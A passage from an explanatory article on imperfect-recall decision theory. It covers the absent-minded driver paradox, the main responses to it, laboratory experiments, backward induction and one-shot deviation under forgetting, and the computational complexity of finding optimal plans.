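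Piccione and Rubinstein agree that this idea suits a team whose members communicate badly, but point out that someone who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. They imagine an officer in the field who cannot describe the enemy's position to an artillery officer but can tell him whether to fire. Similarly, a person might forget a detailed report but remember the conclusion she drew from it. If the agent in the coin example can remember "answer heads" after forgetting the coin, her deviation will work.

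### Reviewing the plan only once

Joseph Halpern keeps the planning stage and lets the driver control the rest of the trip, but restricts when the driver can review his plan. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, Halpern's driver believes that any review takes place at the first exit. He then faces the same problem as in the bar and chooses 2/3 again. Halpern identifies a class of problems, including the driver's, in which this assumption makes the ex ante optimal plans and the time-consistent plans the same.

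Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption hard to justify. The driver might reason that if he wants to change his plan, he would have changed it at the first opportunity, so he must be at the first exit. But then he should also draw an inference when he does not want to change it. He could have been equally content with the plan at an earlier exit, so he may well be at the second.

Halpern also considers what the driver knows about his own strategy. Suppose he switches from 2/3 to 1/3 at the first exit. If he still knows at the second exit that he is using 1/3, he can work out that he has already passed an exit, so the two exits should no longer belong to one information set. If he forgets the switch, it is unclear what ensures that he follows the new rule. A standard decision tree does not represent this knowledge, so Halpern proposes a formal language for stating what an agent knows about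 the strategy it is using. Piccione and Rubinstein note that his was the only paper in the symposium to enrich the model in this way.

### When the present choice also settles later visits

Lipman describes an approach that gives a different answer. At an exit, the driver assumes that whatever rule he picks now will govern this exit and any later one, but that his behaviour at any earlier exit is already settled. The only rule he would then keep is to exit with probability 5/9 (and continue with probability 4/9). This is the time-consistent rule, which is worth less than the best plan when evaluated in the bar.

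Even so, Piccione and Rubinstein report that Lipman and the game theorist Ken Binmore argued that a rule other than the ex ante optimal one can be reasonable. If the driver can reset his future behaviour at every exit, he may not be bound by a plan he made in the bar.

| Approach | Is there a planning stage? | What does the driver control at an exit? | Probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
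| *The Absent-Minded Driver* | Yes | His present action | 2/3 |
| Gilboa | No | His present action | 2/3 if both agents behave alike |
| Battigalli | Yes | His present action, and his behaviour wherever the plan would not take him | 2/3 |
| Halpern | Yes | The rest of the trip, but he reviews only at the first exit | 2/3 |
| Approach described by Lipman | Left open | His present action and all later ones | 4/9 |

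### Assumptions that are not in the tree

Piccione and Rubinstein were not surprised that the paradox disappears under specific assumptions, but they object that the decision tree gives no reason to prefer any of these assumptions over the others. The tree does not specify whether the driver plans in advance, when he makes his decisions, whether he can change his strategy on the way and then change it again, or whether he can randomise. These details are crucial for the driver, although they make no difference to what an agent with perfect recall should do.

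Aumann, Hart and Perry dismissed control over a later exit as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein ask in reply what process would lead the driver to believe that a change now is a one-off and no evidence about his later behaviour, when he knows that he will face identical circumstances again. The challenge is fair, but it also raises a problem for the approach that yields 4/9. If his choice now is evidence about what he will do at a later exit, it is equally good evidence about what he did at an earlier one.

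Aumann, Hart and Perry also challenged Piccione and Rubinstein to describe an explicit scenario that displays a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein replied by pointing out that nobody could produce the barber of the old paradox either, whose customers are exactly the people who never shave themselves. If a scenario has to include a process of reasoning that starts from assumptions guaranteeing consistent behaviour, it contains no paradox by definition.

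The computer program in their reply comes close to such a scenario. The driver types Y to obey the program or N to replace it, and typing N does give the driver control over the later exit. Suppose the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3 and the replacement continues with probability 1/3. A driver who expects to type Y on any other visit values typing N at 9/5 and typing Y at 8/5.

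However, the N key also gives him new options when he plans in the bar. Suppose he types N with probability ¼ whenever the computer offers him the choice. If he types N at the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 1. If he types Y, he reaches the second exit with probability 2/3, where typing N is worth 3 and typing Y is worth 2. His expected payoff is

¼ × 1 + ¾ × 2/3 × (¼ × 3 + ¾ × 2) = 11/8,

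which is more than the 4/3 he gets by always typing Y. A good planner would therefore tell him to type N some of the time, so his wish to do so at an exit need not conflict with the best plan. The replacement program works like a notebook, because it preserves a decision that the driver would otherwise forget, and Piccione and Rubinstein excluded such aids from the original problem. The conflict does return if he cannot randomise between the keys. Always typing Y is then the better plan, since always typing N is worth only 1, but at an exit he prefers N.

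This suggests that whether the driver controls his choices at later exits is partly a factual question. If his decision at the first exit leaves something behind that guides him at the second, the tree should include it. If it leaves nothing behind, then at the first exit he can predict what he will do at the second but cannot determine it. On that reading, Aumann, Hart and Perry's assumption fits the original problem best.

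Piccione and Rubinstein themselves do not favor any one solution. They agree with Lipman that there is no single true way to model how an agent with imperfect recall sees its situation, and say theorists can at most clarify the logic of the alternatives.

### Absent-minded drivers in the laboratory

Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller ran the first experiment on the driver's problem, published in 2002. They suggested that making people truly absent-minded might require drugging them, so they tested Gilboa's two-agent version instead. Deck and Sarangi describe the design in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (2006). Two players received identical payoffs, and each made the decision at one of the two exits. The experimenters assigned these roles at random, and each player had to decide without knowing his role or whether the other had already acted.

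In one treatment, players met randomly chosen partners, and their behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which both randomise. In the other, the same two people played together repeatedly and learned to coordinate, with one staying on the highway and the other exiting. Piccione and Rubinstein had said that a single driver cannot reach this kind of asymmetric outcome.

Deck and Sarangi object that adding a second person changes the problem. Players may be less willing to exit than a solitary driver would be, because exiting also risks someone else's money or because they like to let others decide.

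They therefore tried to induce absent-mindedness in individuals by dividing their attention. Their 54 subjects, mostly undergraduates at the University of Arkansas, used handheld computers in busy places such as the student union. In each of 30 five-second periods, a subject chose whether to stay or exit on a highway map and also matched a letter to earn 10 cents. Each of 15 maps appeared twice, never in consecutive periods. The first appearance represented the first exit, and the second appearance represented the second exit.

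Subjects then took a memory test, in which they said which of 16 maps they had seen before and earned 25 cents per correct answer. In a final, untimed "programming" phase, they gave a single instruction, stay or exit, that applied to both exits of a map. Subjects earned $12.85 on average, including a $2.50 fee for taking part.

The distraction seems to have worked. Setting aside the maps from the first and last periods, which people tend to remember best, subjects correctly identified an average of 7.53 of the other 14, where guessing would yield 7. The difference from guessing was significant in one statistical test but not in another. Subjects were still choosing deliberately, since over 40% of them made the right choices on all three maps where staying was clearly best, which random choice would achieve less than 2% of the time.

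The table shows the results for six maps where the second exit paid the most. Payoffs are in dollars, in the order first exit, second exit, end of the road. The third column compares the payoff at the end of the road with the average payoff of the two exits, which is what a subject would expect from exiting if they thought they were equally likely to be at either one.

| Map | Better single instruction | Better action at equal odds | Took first exit | Took second exit | Stayed to the end |
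|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | Stay | Exit | 65% | 14% | 22% |
| 2, 5, 3 | Stay | Exit | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| 3, 5, 1 | Exit | Exit | 69% | 15% | 17% |
| 2, 4, 1 | Exit | Exit | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| 1, 4, 3 | Stay | Stay | 36% | 20% | 43% |
| 2, 5, 4 | Stay | Stay | 64% | 18% | 18% |

The first two maps have the structure of the driver's problem, and the first is his problem with 1 added to every payoff. On that map, 54% of subjects took the first exit when deciding under distraction but later chose "stay" as their instruction. On the second map, 57% did. Deck and Sarangi conclude that a substantial number of subjects were caught in the paradox.

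Their data could have other explanations. On the last map, staying was better both as an instruction and at equal odds, yet 64% of subjects took the first exit. Deck and Sarangi found this surprising, especially because the map is the same as the one above it except for an extra dollar on every payoff. Whatever made people exit there may also have made them exit on the maps that resemble the driver's problem.

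The comparison with the instructions is also imperfect. Subjects gave their instructions after making their decisions under distraction, so nobody made a plan and then broke it. The instructions also had to be either always stay or always exit, whereas under distraction subjects could do different things on the two appearances. Someone who randomised optimally on the first map would exit a third of the time, and so would often depart from the instruction to stay. Subjects exited about 65% of the time on each appearance of that map, which is closer to the 5/9 in Lipman's approach than to 1/3. But 51% exited both times and 22% stayed both times. Both shares are higher than they would be if everyone had tossed the same biased coin, so some people seem to have been inclined to exit and others to stay.

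The design also removes part of the driver's reasoning. The driver can reach the second exit only by continuing at the first, but a map appeared a second time even if the subject had exited on its first appearance. Seeing the map was therefore no evidence that she had stayed earlier.

Experiments like these can show whether, and how often, distracted people act against the instructions they would give in a calmer moment. They cannot settle which of the two choices is the mistake, because Aumann, Hart and Perry's argument for 2/3 and the case for 4/9 are both about how the driver ought to reason, not how people actually behave.

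## Does backward induction still find the best plan when the agent forgets?

The absent-minded driver cannot start backward induction, because his last choice lies in the same information set as his first. An agent that is never absent-minded can tell its last choice from its earlier ones. But if it forgets other things, it may be unable to work out the best last choice before settling the earlier ones, which in turn depend on the last.

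### Why the method works with perfect recall

Suppose the world is in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The agent can stop or continue, and if it continues, it picks *l* or *r*. The table shows the agent's payoffs.

| | Stop | Continue and pick *l* | Continue and pick *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| State 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

If the agent sees the state and remembers it, it can plan backward from the final choice. It should pick *l* in state 1, for a payoff of 3, and *r* in state 2, for a payoff of 4. Both are better than stopping, so it should continue in either state. Its expected payoff is 3.5.

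If the agent never sees the state, it needs a belief about the state before it can work out the best final choice. It cannot tell the two states apart, so it continues with the same probability in both, and after continuing it still assigns each state probability ½. Picking *l* is then worth 1.5 and picking *r* is worth 2. Stopping is worth 1.5, so the best plan is to continue and pick *r*.

The same reasoning works for any problem with perfect recall. The probability of reaching a point is the product of the probabilities of the chance events and the agent's own actions along the way. With perfect recall, the agent has taken the same actions on the way to every point in an information set, so their probabilities cancel out when it compares how likely the points are. Its beliefs then depend only on chance, so it can work them out before solving any earlier choice. It can find its best last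 action and treat the result as a fixed payoff when it moves back a step.

### A last choice that depends on the first

Now suppose the agent sees the state when it decides whether to stop, but has forgotten it by the time it picks *l* or *r*. This problem has the same structure as one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples. If the agent continues with probability *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2, then at the final choice it should give state 1 a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Picking *l* is worth 3*a*/(*a* + *b*) and picking *r* is worth 4*b*/(*a* + *b*), so *l* is better if 3*a* > 4*b*.

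The agent's earlier choices no longer cancel out, so it cannot solve the final choice without knowing *a* and *b*. It cannot solve the earlier choices first either, because it should continue only in state 1 if it is going to pick *l*, and only in state 2 if it is going to pick *r*.

Two plans support themselves:

- **Stop in state 1, continue in state 2, pick *r*.** If the agent reaches the final choice, it must be in state 2, where *r* is best. Given that it will pick *r*, it is right to stop in state 1 (2 is better than 0) and continue in state 2 (4 is better than 1). The plan is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3.
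- **Continue in state 1, stop in state 2, pick *l*.** If the agent reaches the final choice, it must be in state 1, where *l* is best. Given that it will pick *l*, it is right to continue in state 1 (3 is better than 2) and stop in state 2 (1 is better than 0). The plan is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.

An agent following the second plan would find nothing wrong with any of its three choices individually, even though the first plan is worth 50% more.

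The agent might try to break the circle by guessing its final belief. If it starts by assuming that the two states are equally likely at the final choice, it will pick *r* and find the better plan. But this guess works only by luck, and it fails if *r* yields only 2.5 in state 2. At equal odds, *l* is then worth 1.5 and *r* is worth 1.25, so the agent settles on *l* and ends up with the plan worth 2, even though the plan with *r* is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 2.5 = 2.25.

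A reliable method is to fix the final answer, find the best earlier choices given that answer, repeat this for the other answer, and compare the two plans. This is quick when the agent forgets before only one question. With 20 such questions, there are over a million combinations of answers to try.

The ex ante optimal plan, worth 3, is not time consistent. An agent that has adopted it and then sees state 1 would like to continue and pick *l*, which would give it 3 instead of 2. No plan is time consistent here, because the agent always wants to continue and pick *l* in state 1 and *r* in state 2. It could do both with perfect recall, but an agent that forgets the state has to make the same choice between *l* and *r* in both states.

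### When optimal plans and time-consistent plans coincide

An agent may also fail in the opposite way, by being content with a plan that is far from the best. Piccione and Rubinstein show this with a problem in which the order of events is uncertain. A coin toss determines whether the agent visits a red room or a blue room first. In each room it sees the colour but cannot tell whether it has already been in the other room. It gets 3 if it stops in the first room, 0 if it stops in the second, and 2 if it never stops.

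The best plan is to stop in both rooms, which guarantees 3. Suppose the agent instead plans to continue in both. When it finds itself in the red room, it is equally likely to be on its first visit or its second. Stopping is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 it gets by continuing in both rooms. Continuing in the red room but stopping in the blue room is worth 1. The same holds in the blue room, so the plan to continue is time consistent even though it is worth less than the plan to stop.

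Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 2 identifies a class of problems in which neither failure occurs. These problems have no absent-mindedness, and whenever the paths to two points in the same information set split at a chance event, the agent passes through the same information sets on both paths. In these problems, a behavioural strategy is ex ante optimal if and only if it is time consistent.

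The condition allows an agent to forget its own choices, because it does not restrict paths that split at one of those choices, so the password problem meets it. In that problem, the plan to enter L twice is not time consistent, since at the first entry the user would rather switch to entering R twice. The stop-or-continue problem fails the condition because the paths split when chance picks the state, and the agent then passes through "saw state 1" on one path and "saw state 2" on the other. The two-rooms problem also fails it, because an agent in the blue room has been through the red room on one path and not on the other.

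The first of the proof's two halves shows that an ex ante optimal plan is time consistent. Suppose it were not, so that on reaching some information set *X* the agent could gain by switching to a new plan for the rest of the problem. The agent might be unable to include this switch in its original plan, because a later information set might contain some points that come after *X* and some that do not, and the agent must act the same way at both. Under the condition, however, the paths to two such points must part at one of the agent's own choices. Without absent-mindedness the agent can restrict itself to deterministic plans, and a deterministic plan takes only one branch at that choice, so it never reaches both kinds of point. The agent could therefore have adopted the improvement from the start, which contradicts the assumption that the original plan was optimal.

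The second half starts from the information sets the agent can reach before making any choice. The condition ensures that no point in these sets comes after an earlier choice, so the agent's plan doesn't affect how likely it is to reach them. The value of a plan is then a weighted sum of its values at these sets, plus a constant for any paths on which the agent never acts. A time-consistent plan maximises every term in the sum, so it maximises the total. In the two-room example, either room can come second, so the argument has no such set to start from.

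### Forgetting that starts with the agent's own actions

Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, connects Piccione and Rubinstein's result to Okada's condition of "occurrence memory", under which an agent recalls everything it has observed but may forget what it did.

A-loss recall, which Kaneko and Kline introduced in 1995, is a weaker condition. Take two points *x* and *y* in the same information set, and suppose the agent took action *c* at information set *v* on the way to *x*. Then either it also took *c* at *v* on the way to *y*, or it took different actions on the two paths at some information set. The agent can therefore forget observations, but only if it has also forgotten an action of its own that separates the two paths.

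For example, suppose someone chooses which of two offices to visit without seeing the result of a coin toss. Later she forgets which office she visited and what it looked like. The path "heads, left office" splits from the path "tails, right office" at the coin toss, and she saw different things on each, so Proposition 2 does not apply. But the problem has A-loss recall, because what she forgot traces back to her own choice of office. In the stop-or-continue problem, by contrast, the agent has continued on both paths to the final question, so no action of its own separates them.

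Kline's *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002) showed that optimal and time-consistent plans still coincide under A-loss recall. A single agent with A-loss recall can also use backward induction by applying it to a refined version of the problem, using a construction from *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016). This version, called the coarsest perfect-recall refinement, splits the original information sets just enough to give the agent perfect recall. Under A-loss recall, every deterministic plan for the refined problem corresponds to one that the forgetful agent can carry out. This is because an agent following a deterministic plan can reach at most one part of each split information set, so it never needs to tell the parts apart.

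In the password problem, for example, a user who could remember his first entry would repeat it, whichever it was. Repeating L is worth 1 and repeating R is worth 2, so he would start with R. He can follow this plan without memory by deciding in advance to enter R both times. The same method fails in the stop-or-continue problem, where the best plan for the refined problem is worth 3.5 but requires different answers in the two states, which the forgetful agent cannot give.

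Outside A-loss recall, the only time-consistent plan may be worse than the best plan even if the agent is not absent-minded. In Kline's example, the time-consistent plan is worth 3/2 and the best plan is worth 2. The following problem gives the same values. A coin toss determines whether the agent goes straight to a final question or first enters a room where it can stop for a payoff of 2. If it continues, it forgets that it was in the room and faces the same final question. At the question, *L* yields 3 if the agent came through the room, and *R* yields 2 if it did not. Any other answer yields 0.

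The best plan is to stop in the room and answer *R*, which guarantees a payoff of 2. But an agent in the room would rather go on and answer *L*, for a payoff of 3. The only plan it would not want to revise is therefore to go on and answer *L*, which has an expected payoff of ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 3/2. The absent-minded driver faces the same problem, but this agent is not absent-minded. Kline attributes the gap to the agent maximising over only the remainder of the problem at each information set, while the best plan maximises over the whole problem.

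### Changing the definition of backward induction

Kline applied the standard definitions from game theory unchanged to players who forget. One of these defines sequential equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best for the rest of the game at every information set, given suitable beliefs. Hillas and Kvasov (2020), in *Backward induction in games without perfect recall*, object to this. The original definitions of sequential equilibrium and related concepts make formal sense without perfect recall, but the theorists who proposed them explicitly restricted them to games with it. Hillas and Kvasov think those theorists knew the definitions would not be right for other games.

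They illustrate the difficulty with a two-player, zero-sum game adapted from Kuhn. Chance picks one of the players, who chooses whether to go in or stay out. If that player goes in, player 1 then chooses *S* or *D*, having forgotten which of them went in. In the only equilibrium, player 1 follows the plan "go in, choose *S*" with probability ¼ and the plan "stay out, choose *D*" with probability ¾, so he never goes in and then chooses *D*. No behavioural strategy can link his two choices in this way, so the game has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

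Hillas and Kvasov explain why this should not be surprising. The usual definition lets a player coordinate his behaviour across several information sets when he considers deviating, but not in the equilibrium itself. A theorist could rule out coordination in both places by treating each information set as a separate player, but Hillas and Kvasov instead allow it in both.

The stop-or-continue problem has a similar mismatch. When the agent sees state 1 and wants to switch to *l*, it imagines changing its answer for state 1 alone, but any plan it makes at the outset has to give one answer for both states.

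Hillas and Kvasov propose new definitions that give the same equilibria as the old ones when every player has perfect recall. When some players forget, the new sequential equilibria are still Nash equilibria, meaning no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. With only one player, a Nash equilibrium is an ex ante optimal plan, so under these definitions an agent that reasons backwards can no longer end up with the plan worth 3/2. This restores the link between backward induction and the best plan, but it does not make the best plan easier to find.

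### Finding the best plan is hard

The expected payoff of a behavioural strategy is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions. In the stop-or-continue problem, if *q* is the probability of picking *l*, the expected payoff is

3/2 − *a* + (3/2)*b* + (3/2)*aq* − 2*bq*.

The products *aq* and *bq* appear because some paths pass through two choices. The degree of the polynomial is at most the largest number of choices on any path. For the absent-minded driver, the polynomial is 4*p* − 3*p*².

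Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove that the translation also works in the other direction. Any polynomial whose variables are action probabilities is the expected payoff of some decision problem. In that problem, chance first picks one term of the polynomial. The agent then passes through an information set for each variable in the term, and it gets a payoff only if it takes the right action every time. If a variable is squared, the agent visits that variable's information set twice. Planning with imperfect recall is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials in general.

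With perfect recall, the products do no harm. Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that an algorithm can find an optimal plan in an amount of time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. They also gave an early proof that the problem is NP-hard without perfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues show how little it takes to make it hard. They consider the question of whether any plan reaches a given target payoff. This is NP-hard in each of the following cases:

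- The agent has a single information set, which it may visit more than once, and the tree is only three moves deep.
- The agent is not absent-minded, has two actions at each information set, and the tree is four moves deep.
- The agent is not absent-minded, has three actions at each information set, and the tree is three moves deep.

The proof for the last case starts from a problem theorists already knew to be hard, that of finding the best joint strategy for a team whose members have the same payoffs.

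Settling for a nearly optimal plan may not make the problem easier. Tewolde and colleagues show that, with one information set, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in a reasonable time unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Absent-mindedness seems to make the problem even harder. Without it, some deterministic plan is optimal, so we can quickly check whether a proposed plan reaches the target. But when the agent is absent-minded, the only optimal plans may use irrational probabilities, which fractions can't express exactly. In 2020 Gimbert and co-authors showed that deciding whether any plan reaches the target is, in general, as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Researchers do not know whether there is always a short proof that such a plan exists when one does.

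These results describe the worst case, and some forgetful agents face easier problems. With A-loss recall, for example, Čermák and colleagues' method is fast, although converting another problem into this form can make the tree exponentially larger.

### Proofs made of squares

One way to prove that a plan is optimal is to rewrite the gap between its payoff and the payoff of any other plan as a sum of squares. For the absent-minded driver,

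4/3 − (4*p* − 3*p*²) = 3(*p* − 2/3)².

The right-hand side is never negative, so no plan is worth more than 4/3, and it is zero only when *p* = 2/3.

*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) turns this idea into a general method. A computer looks for a proof of this kind that a given target is an upper bound, using polynomials of limited degree. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem for which good algorithms exist. If the lowest bound found is too high, the computer can move to the next level of the method, which allows polynomials of a higher degree.

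For any single-agent problem, the bounds approach the value of the best plan as the level rises. For almost all payoffs, a version of the method reaches that value exactly after finitely many levels. If the agent is not absent-minded and has n information sets, another version is exact by level n + 1. The first level is enough when a sum-of-squares proof can show that the payoff function curves downwards everywhere, as in the driver's problem.

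Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 50 random polynomials for each problem size, with three actions at every information set. In every case they report, the method found a plan and proved it optimal. They compared it with a local search that starts from a random plan and keeps making small improvements. On average, this search reached the best plan in 71% to 88% of runs, depending on the problem size, but on some problems it did so in only about 1% of runs.

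The time needed to guarantee an optimal plan grows quickly with the number of information sets. With polynomials of degree 4, the average running time rose from 0.02 seconds for two information sets to about 44 minutes for nine. With degree 6, six information sets took 28 minutes. The test problems were random polynomials, so we do not know whether trees from real applications would be easier or harder.

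### Paying only for what the agent forgets

Another approach is to convert the problem into one with perfect recall. The computation this takes depends on how much the agent forgets. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for games between two players, or two teams, with opposed interests, treating each team as a single player with imperfect recall.

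They convert such a game into a "belief game", an equivalent game in which each player has perfect recall, so that any standard method can solve it. The belief game can be exponentially larger than the original. Many of its parts repeat, however, and by representing each player's strategies as a graph with shared branches, they avoid storing the same part many times. If the original tree has *N* points and at most *b* actions at each, the size of this graph grows at most in proportion to

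*N*(*b* + 1)^(*k* + 1),

where *k* measures how much information the player can forget. So a large tree may be manageable if the player forgets little. In their experiments, the method was much faster than earlier ones when *k* was low.

Carminati and colleagues argue that it is not possible to do much better. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm, even for a single player, has a running time that is polynomial in the size of the tree multiplied by a factor that depends only on *k*. Their construction also requires every point in an information set to be equally deep in the tree, which rules out the absent-minded driver and the agent with the two coloured rooms.

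### What restored memory is worth

An agent that could restore its memory might avoid these difficulties, but the gain depends on the problem. In the stop-or-continue problem, perfect recall raises the best expected payoff from 3 to 3.5. In problems with A-loss recall, restoring memory doesn't help a single agent, because it can already carry out the best plan for the version with perfect recall.

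In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) consider problems without absent-mindedness and restore just enough information to give the agent perfect recall. They define the value of recall as the largest possible ratio, over all non-negative payoffs, of what the agent can earn with perfect recall to what it can earn without it. This value depends only on the tree and on what the agent forgets. For the stop-or-continue problem, it is 2. The ratio reaches 2 when the agent earns 1 for *l* in state 1 and for *r* in state 2, and nothing otherwise. An agent that remembers the state then always earns 1, while one that forgets it earns 1 only half the time.

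To calculate the value of recall in general, Berker and colleagues fix a deterministic plan for the agent with restored memory and list the end points it can reach. They then build a "conflict graph" by drawing a line between two end points if no single plan of the forgetful agent could reach both, because they require different actions at the same original information set. The forgetful agent can only collect payoffs from end points with no lines between them, while the agent with restored memory can collect from all of them. For that plan, the largest possible ratio between their payoffs is the graph's fractional chromatic number, which is the smallest number of groups needed to cover the points if no group may contain two points joined by a line and fractions of groups are allowed. The value of recall is the highest such number over all plans.

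The value of recall need not be a whole number. Imagine five equally likely cases arranged in a ring, where each pair of neighbours shares a yes-or-no question but needs opposite answers to it. The agent sees which case it is in, then faces the two questions for that case and earns 1 if it answers both correctly. An agent that remembers the case always succeeds. If it forgets, it must give each question a fixed answer, so it cannot succeed in two neighbouring cases. Any three of the five cases include two neighbours, so it succeeds in at most two cases, or 2/5 of the time, and the value of recall is 5/2.

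Berker and colleagues suggest that the value of recall could help someone who has to decide what an agent may remember before knowing what the agent will be used for, as when writing a privacy rule. If the value is low, the agent is guaranteed to lose little by forgetting, whatever the payoffs turn out to be. But checking whether the value reaches a given threshold is generally even harder than an NP-complete problem, unless complexity classes that most researchers believe to be distinct are the same. Even when the best plan for the agent with restored memory is known, it is hard to work out how much of that plan's payoff the forgetful agent could have earned.

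## Is a plan optimal if no single change of action improves it?

Since the best plan can be hard to find, an agent might check a plan it already has by changing one action at a time. An agent with ten information sets and three actions at each has 59,049 pure strategies, but only 20 of them differ from any given one at exactly one information set. An agent with perfect recall needs to consider only these single changes. If the agent has imperfect recall, a plan can be much worse than the best one even when no single change improves it.

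### Why the test works with perfect recall

The one-shot deviation principle comes from dynamic programming, the study of how to solve problems that unfold in stages. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, credits David Blackwell with first formulating it, in 1965. Battigalli (2026), in *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*, states that in a finite problem where the agent observes everything that happens, a plan passes the one-shot deviation test exactly when backward induction would select it.

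When the agent cannot observe everything, the test also depends on its beliefs. *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* states the principle that if a player cannot raise his expected payoff by deviating at any one of his information sets alone, he cannot raise it by deviating at any collection of them. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996), in *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, showed that this holds if, roughly, the player's belief at a later information set follows from his belief at an earlier one. For a single agent with perfect recall, the probabilities of the chance events provide such beliefs.

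The proof works backwards from the end of the problem. Suppose plan *b* passes the test at every information set, and someone claims another plan, *c*, is better.

1. Find a last information set at which *c* differs from *b*. From there on, the two plans differ only in the action they take at that set.
2. Change *c* so that it takes *b*'s action there. Since *b* passes the test, this does not lower the agent's expected payoff from that point on.
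3. Repeat with the last remaining difference until *c* has turned into *b*.

No step makes *c* worse, so *c* cannot have been better than *b* in the first place.

Step 2 requires perfect recall. The test at an information set uses the beliefs of an agent that followed *b*, but the agent in the proof arrives there by following *c*. With perfect recall, its beliefs there are the same under either plan, because they depend only on chance.

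### The forgotten password

In the password problem, entering L twice gives a payoff of 1, entering R twice gives 2, and a mismatch gives 0. No single change of action improves the plan to enter L twice, even though entering R twice is better.

The proof fails if we try to turn the better plan, R twice, into L twice. The plans last differ at the second entry. A user following the L plan is right to enter L there, since he believes he entered L before. But a user following the R plan entered R before, so changing his second entry to L lowers his payoff from 2 to 0.

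If the user could remember his first entry, he would have two information sets at the second, "entered L" and "entered R". A plan to always enter L would then fail the test at "entered R", where switching to R raises his payoff from 0 to 2. Once he has corrected this, he can also gain by starting with R. His original plan never reaches "entered R", so he finds the mistake only if he also checks the information sets that the plan avoids. The forgetful user can't find it this way because he has a single information set for the second entry, and there he expects to have entered L.

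The loss can be as large as we like. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, point out that no single change of action improves on L twice even if we raise the payoff for R twice from 2 to any larger number. They compare the problem to a team whose two members have settled on the worse of two ways to coordinate, and neither can improve the result alone.

### One visit or every visit?

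For an absent-minded agent, it is not clear what counts as a single change of action. If the agent passes through the same information set twice, it could change its action on one visit or on both.

Piccione and Rubinstein approach the question by dividing the agent into "selves". Strotz had used this idea for people whose preferences change over time, treating each moment of choice as a separate decision maker who cannot control the others. With perfect recall, a self can work out what later selves will do and choose accordingly, and its beliefs do not depend on what earlier selves chose. With imperfect recall, its beliefs can depend on those earlier choices, so it also has to make an assumption about them.

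Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy "modified multiself consistent" if, at every information set it has some chance of reaching, it only takes actions with the highest expected payoff. This payoff is calculated using thirding beliefs, assuming that the agent follows the strategy on all other visits.

Aumann, Hart and Perry test the driver's strategy by checking whether any single change of action improves it. A strategy that passes is a CDT equilibrium, named after causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. On this view, the driver's choice at one exit does not cause him to make the same choice at the other.

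### Why the best plan always passes

Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 3 states that every ex ante optimal strategy is modified multiself consistent. This is not obvious, because the test includes changes in which the agent does one thing on its first visit to an information set and another on its second, which an absent-minded agent cannot plan to do.

The proof replaces one large change on a single visit with a small change on every visit. Suppose the agent would gain *g*, on average, by taking action *a*′ instead of *a* on a single visit, and that it makes *N* visits to this information set on average. If it instead shifts a small probability *ε* from *a* to *a*′ on every visit, the chance that this alters its action on exactly one visit is about *εN*, and the chance that it alters two or more is at most of order *ε*². The expected payoff therefore rises by about *εNg*, plus or minus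 a term of order *ε*². If *ε* is small enough, the first term outweighs the second, so the new strategy is better and the original was not optimal.

For example, suppose the absent-minded driver plans to continue with probability ½. He reaches 1.5 exits per trip on average, and continuing on a single visit adds 2/3 to his expected payoff compared with exiting. If he raises his probability of continuing by 0.01, the formula predicts a gain of 0.01 × 1.5 × 2/3 = 0.01. His expected payoff rises from 1.25 to 1.2597, which is 0.0003 less than predicted because the formula leaves out the second-order term.

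The converse of Proposition 3 is false. L twice in the password problem is modified multiself consistent but not optimal.

### Single visits and slopes

The same argument connects the test to calculus. The partial derivative of the payoff polynomial with respect to an action's probability measures how fast the expected payoff rises as that probability increases. Tewolde and colleagues state the connection as follows:

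partial derivative for an action = expected number of visits × value of taking that action on a single visit.

To see why, consider a path on which the agent takes action *a* twice at the same information set. If *p* is the probability of *a*, the probability of this path contains the factor *p*², whose derivative is *p* + *p*. The first *p* is the factor we get if the agent takes *a* for certain on its first visit and follows its usual rule on the second, and the second *p* is the factor we get if the visits are swapped. The derivative therefore adds up the effects of fixing the action on one visit at a time.

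We can check this for the driver. If he continues with probability *c* and exits with probability *e*, his expected payoff is 4*ce* + *c*². The partial derivative is 4*e* + 2*c* for continuing and 4*c* for exiting. At his best plan, *c* = 2/3 and *e* = 1/3, so both derivatives are 8/3. Dividing each by 5/3, the average number of exits he reaches, gives 8/5 for each action, which matches the earlier calculation.

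At any maximum, the actions the agent uses at an information set must have equal partial derivatives, and no unused action can have a higher one. Otherwise the agent could gain by shifting some probability to the action with the higher derivative. These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a maximum under constraints. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the CDT equilibria are exactly the strategies that satisfy them.

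A CDT equilibrium can be a poor plan because first-order conditions describe the slope of the payoff at one point, and that slope can be zero at a minimum or on a flat stretch as well as at a maximum.

### Changing every visit at once

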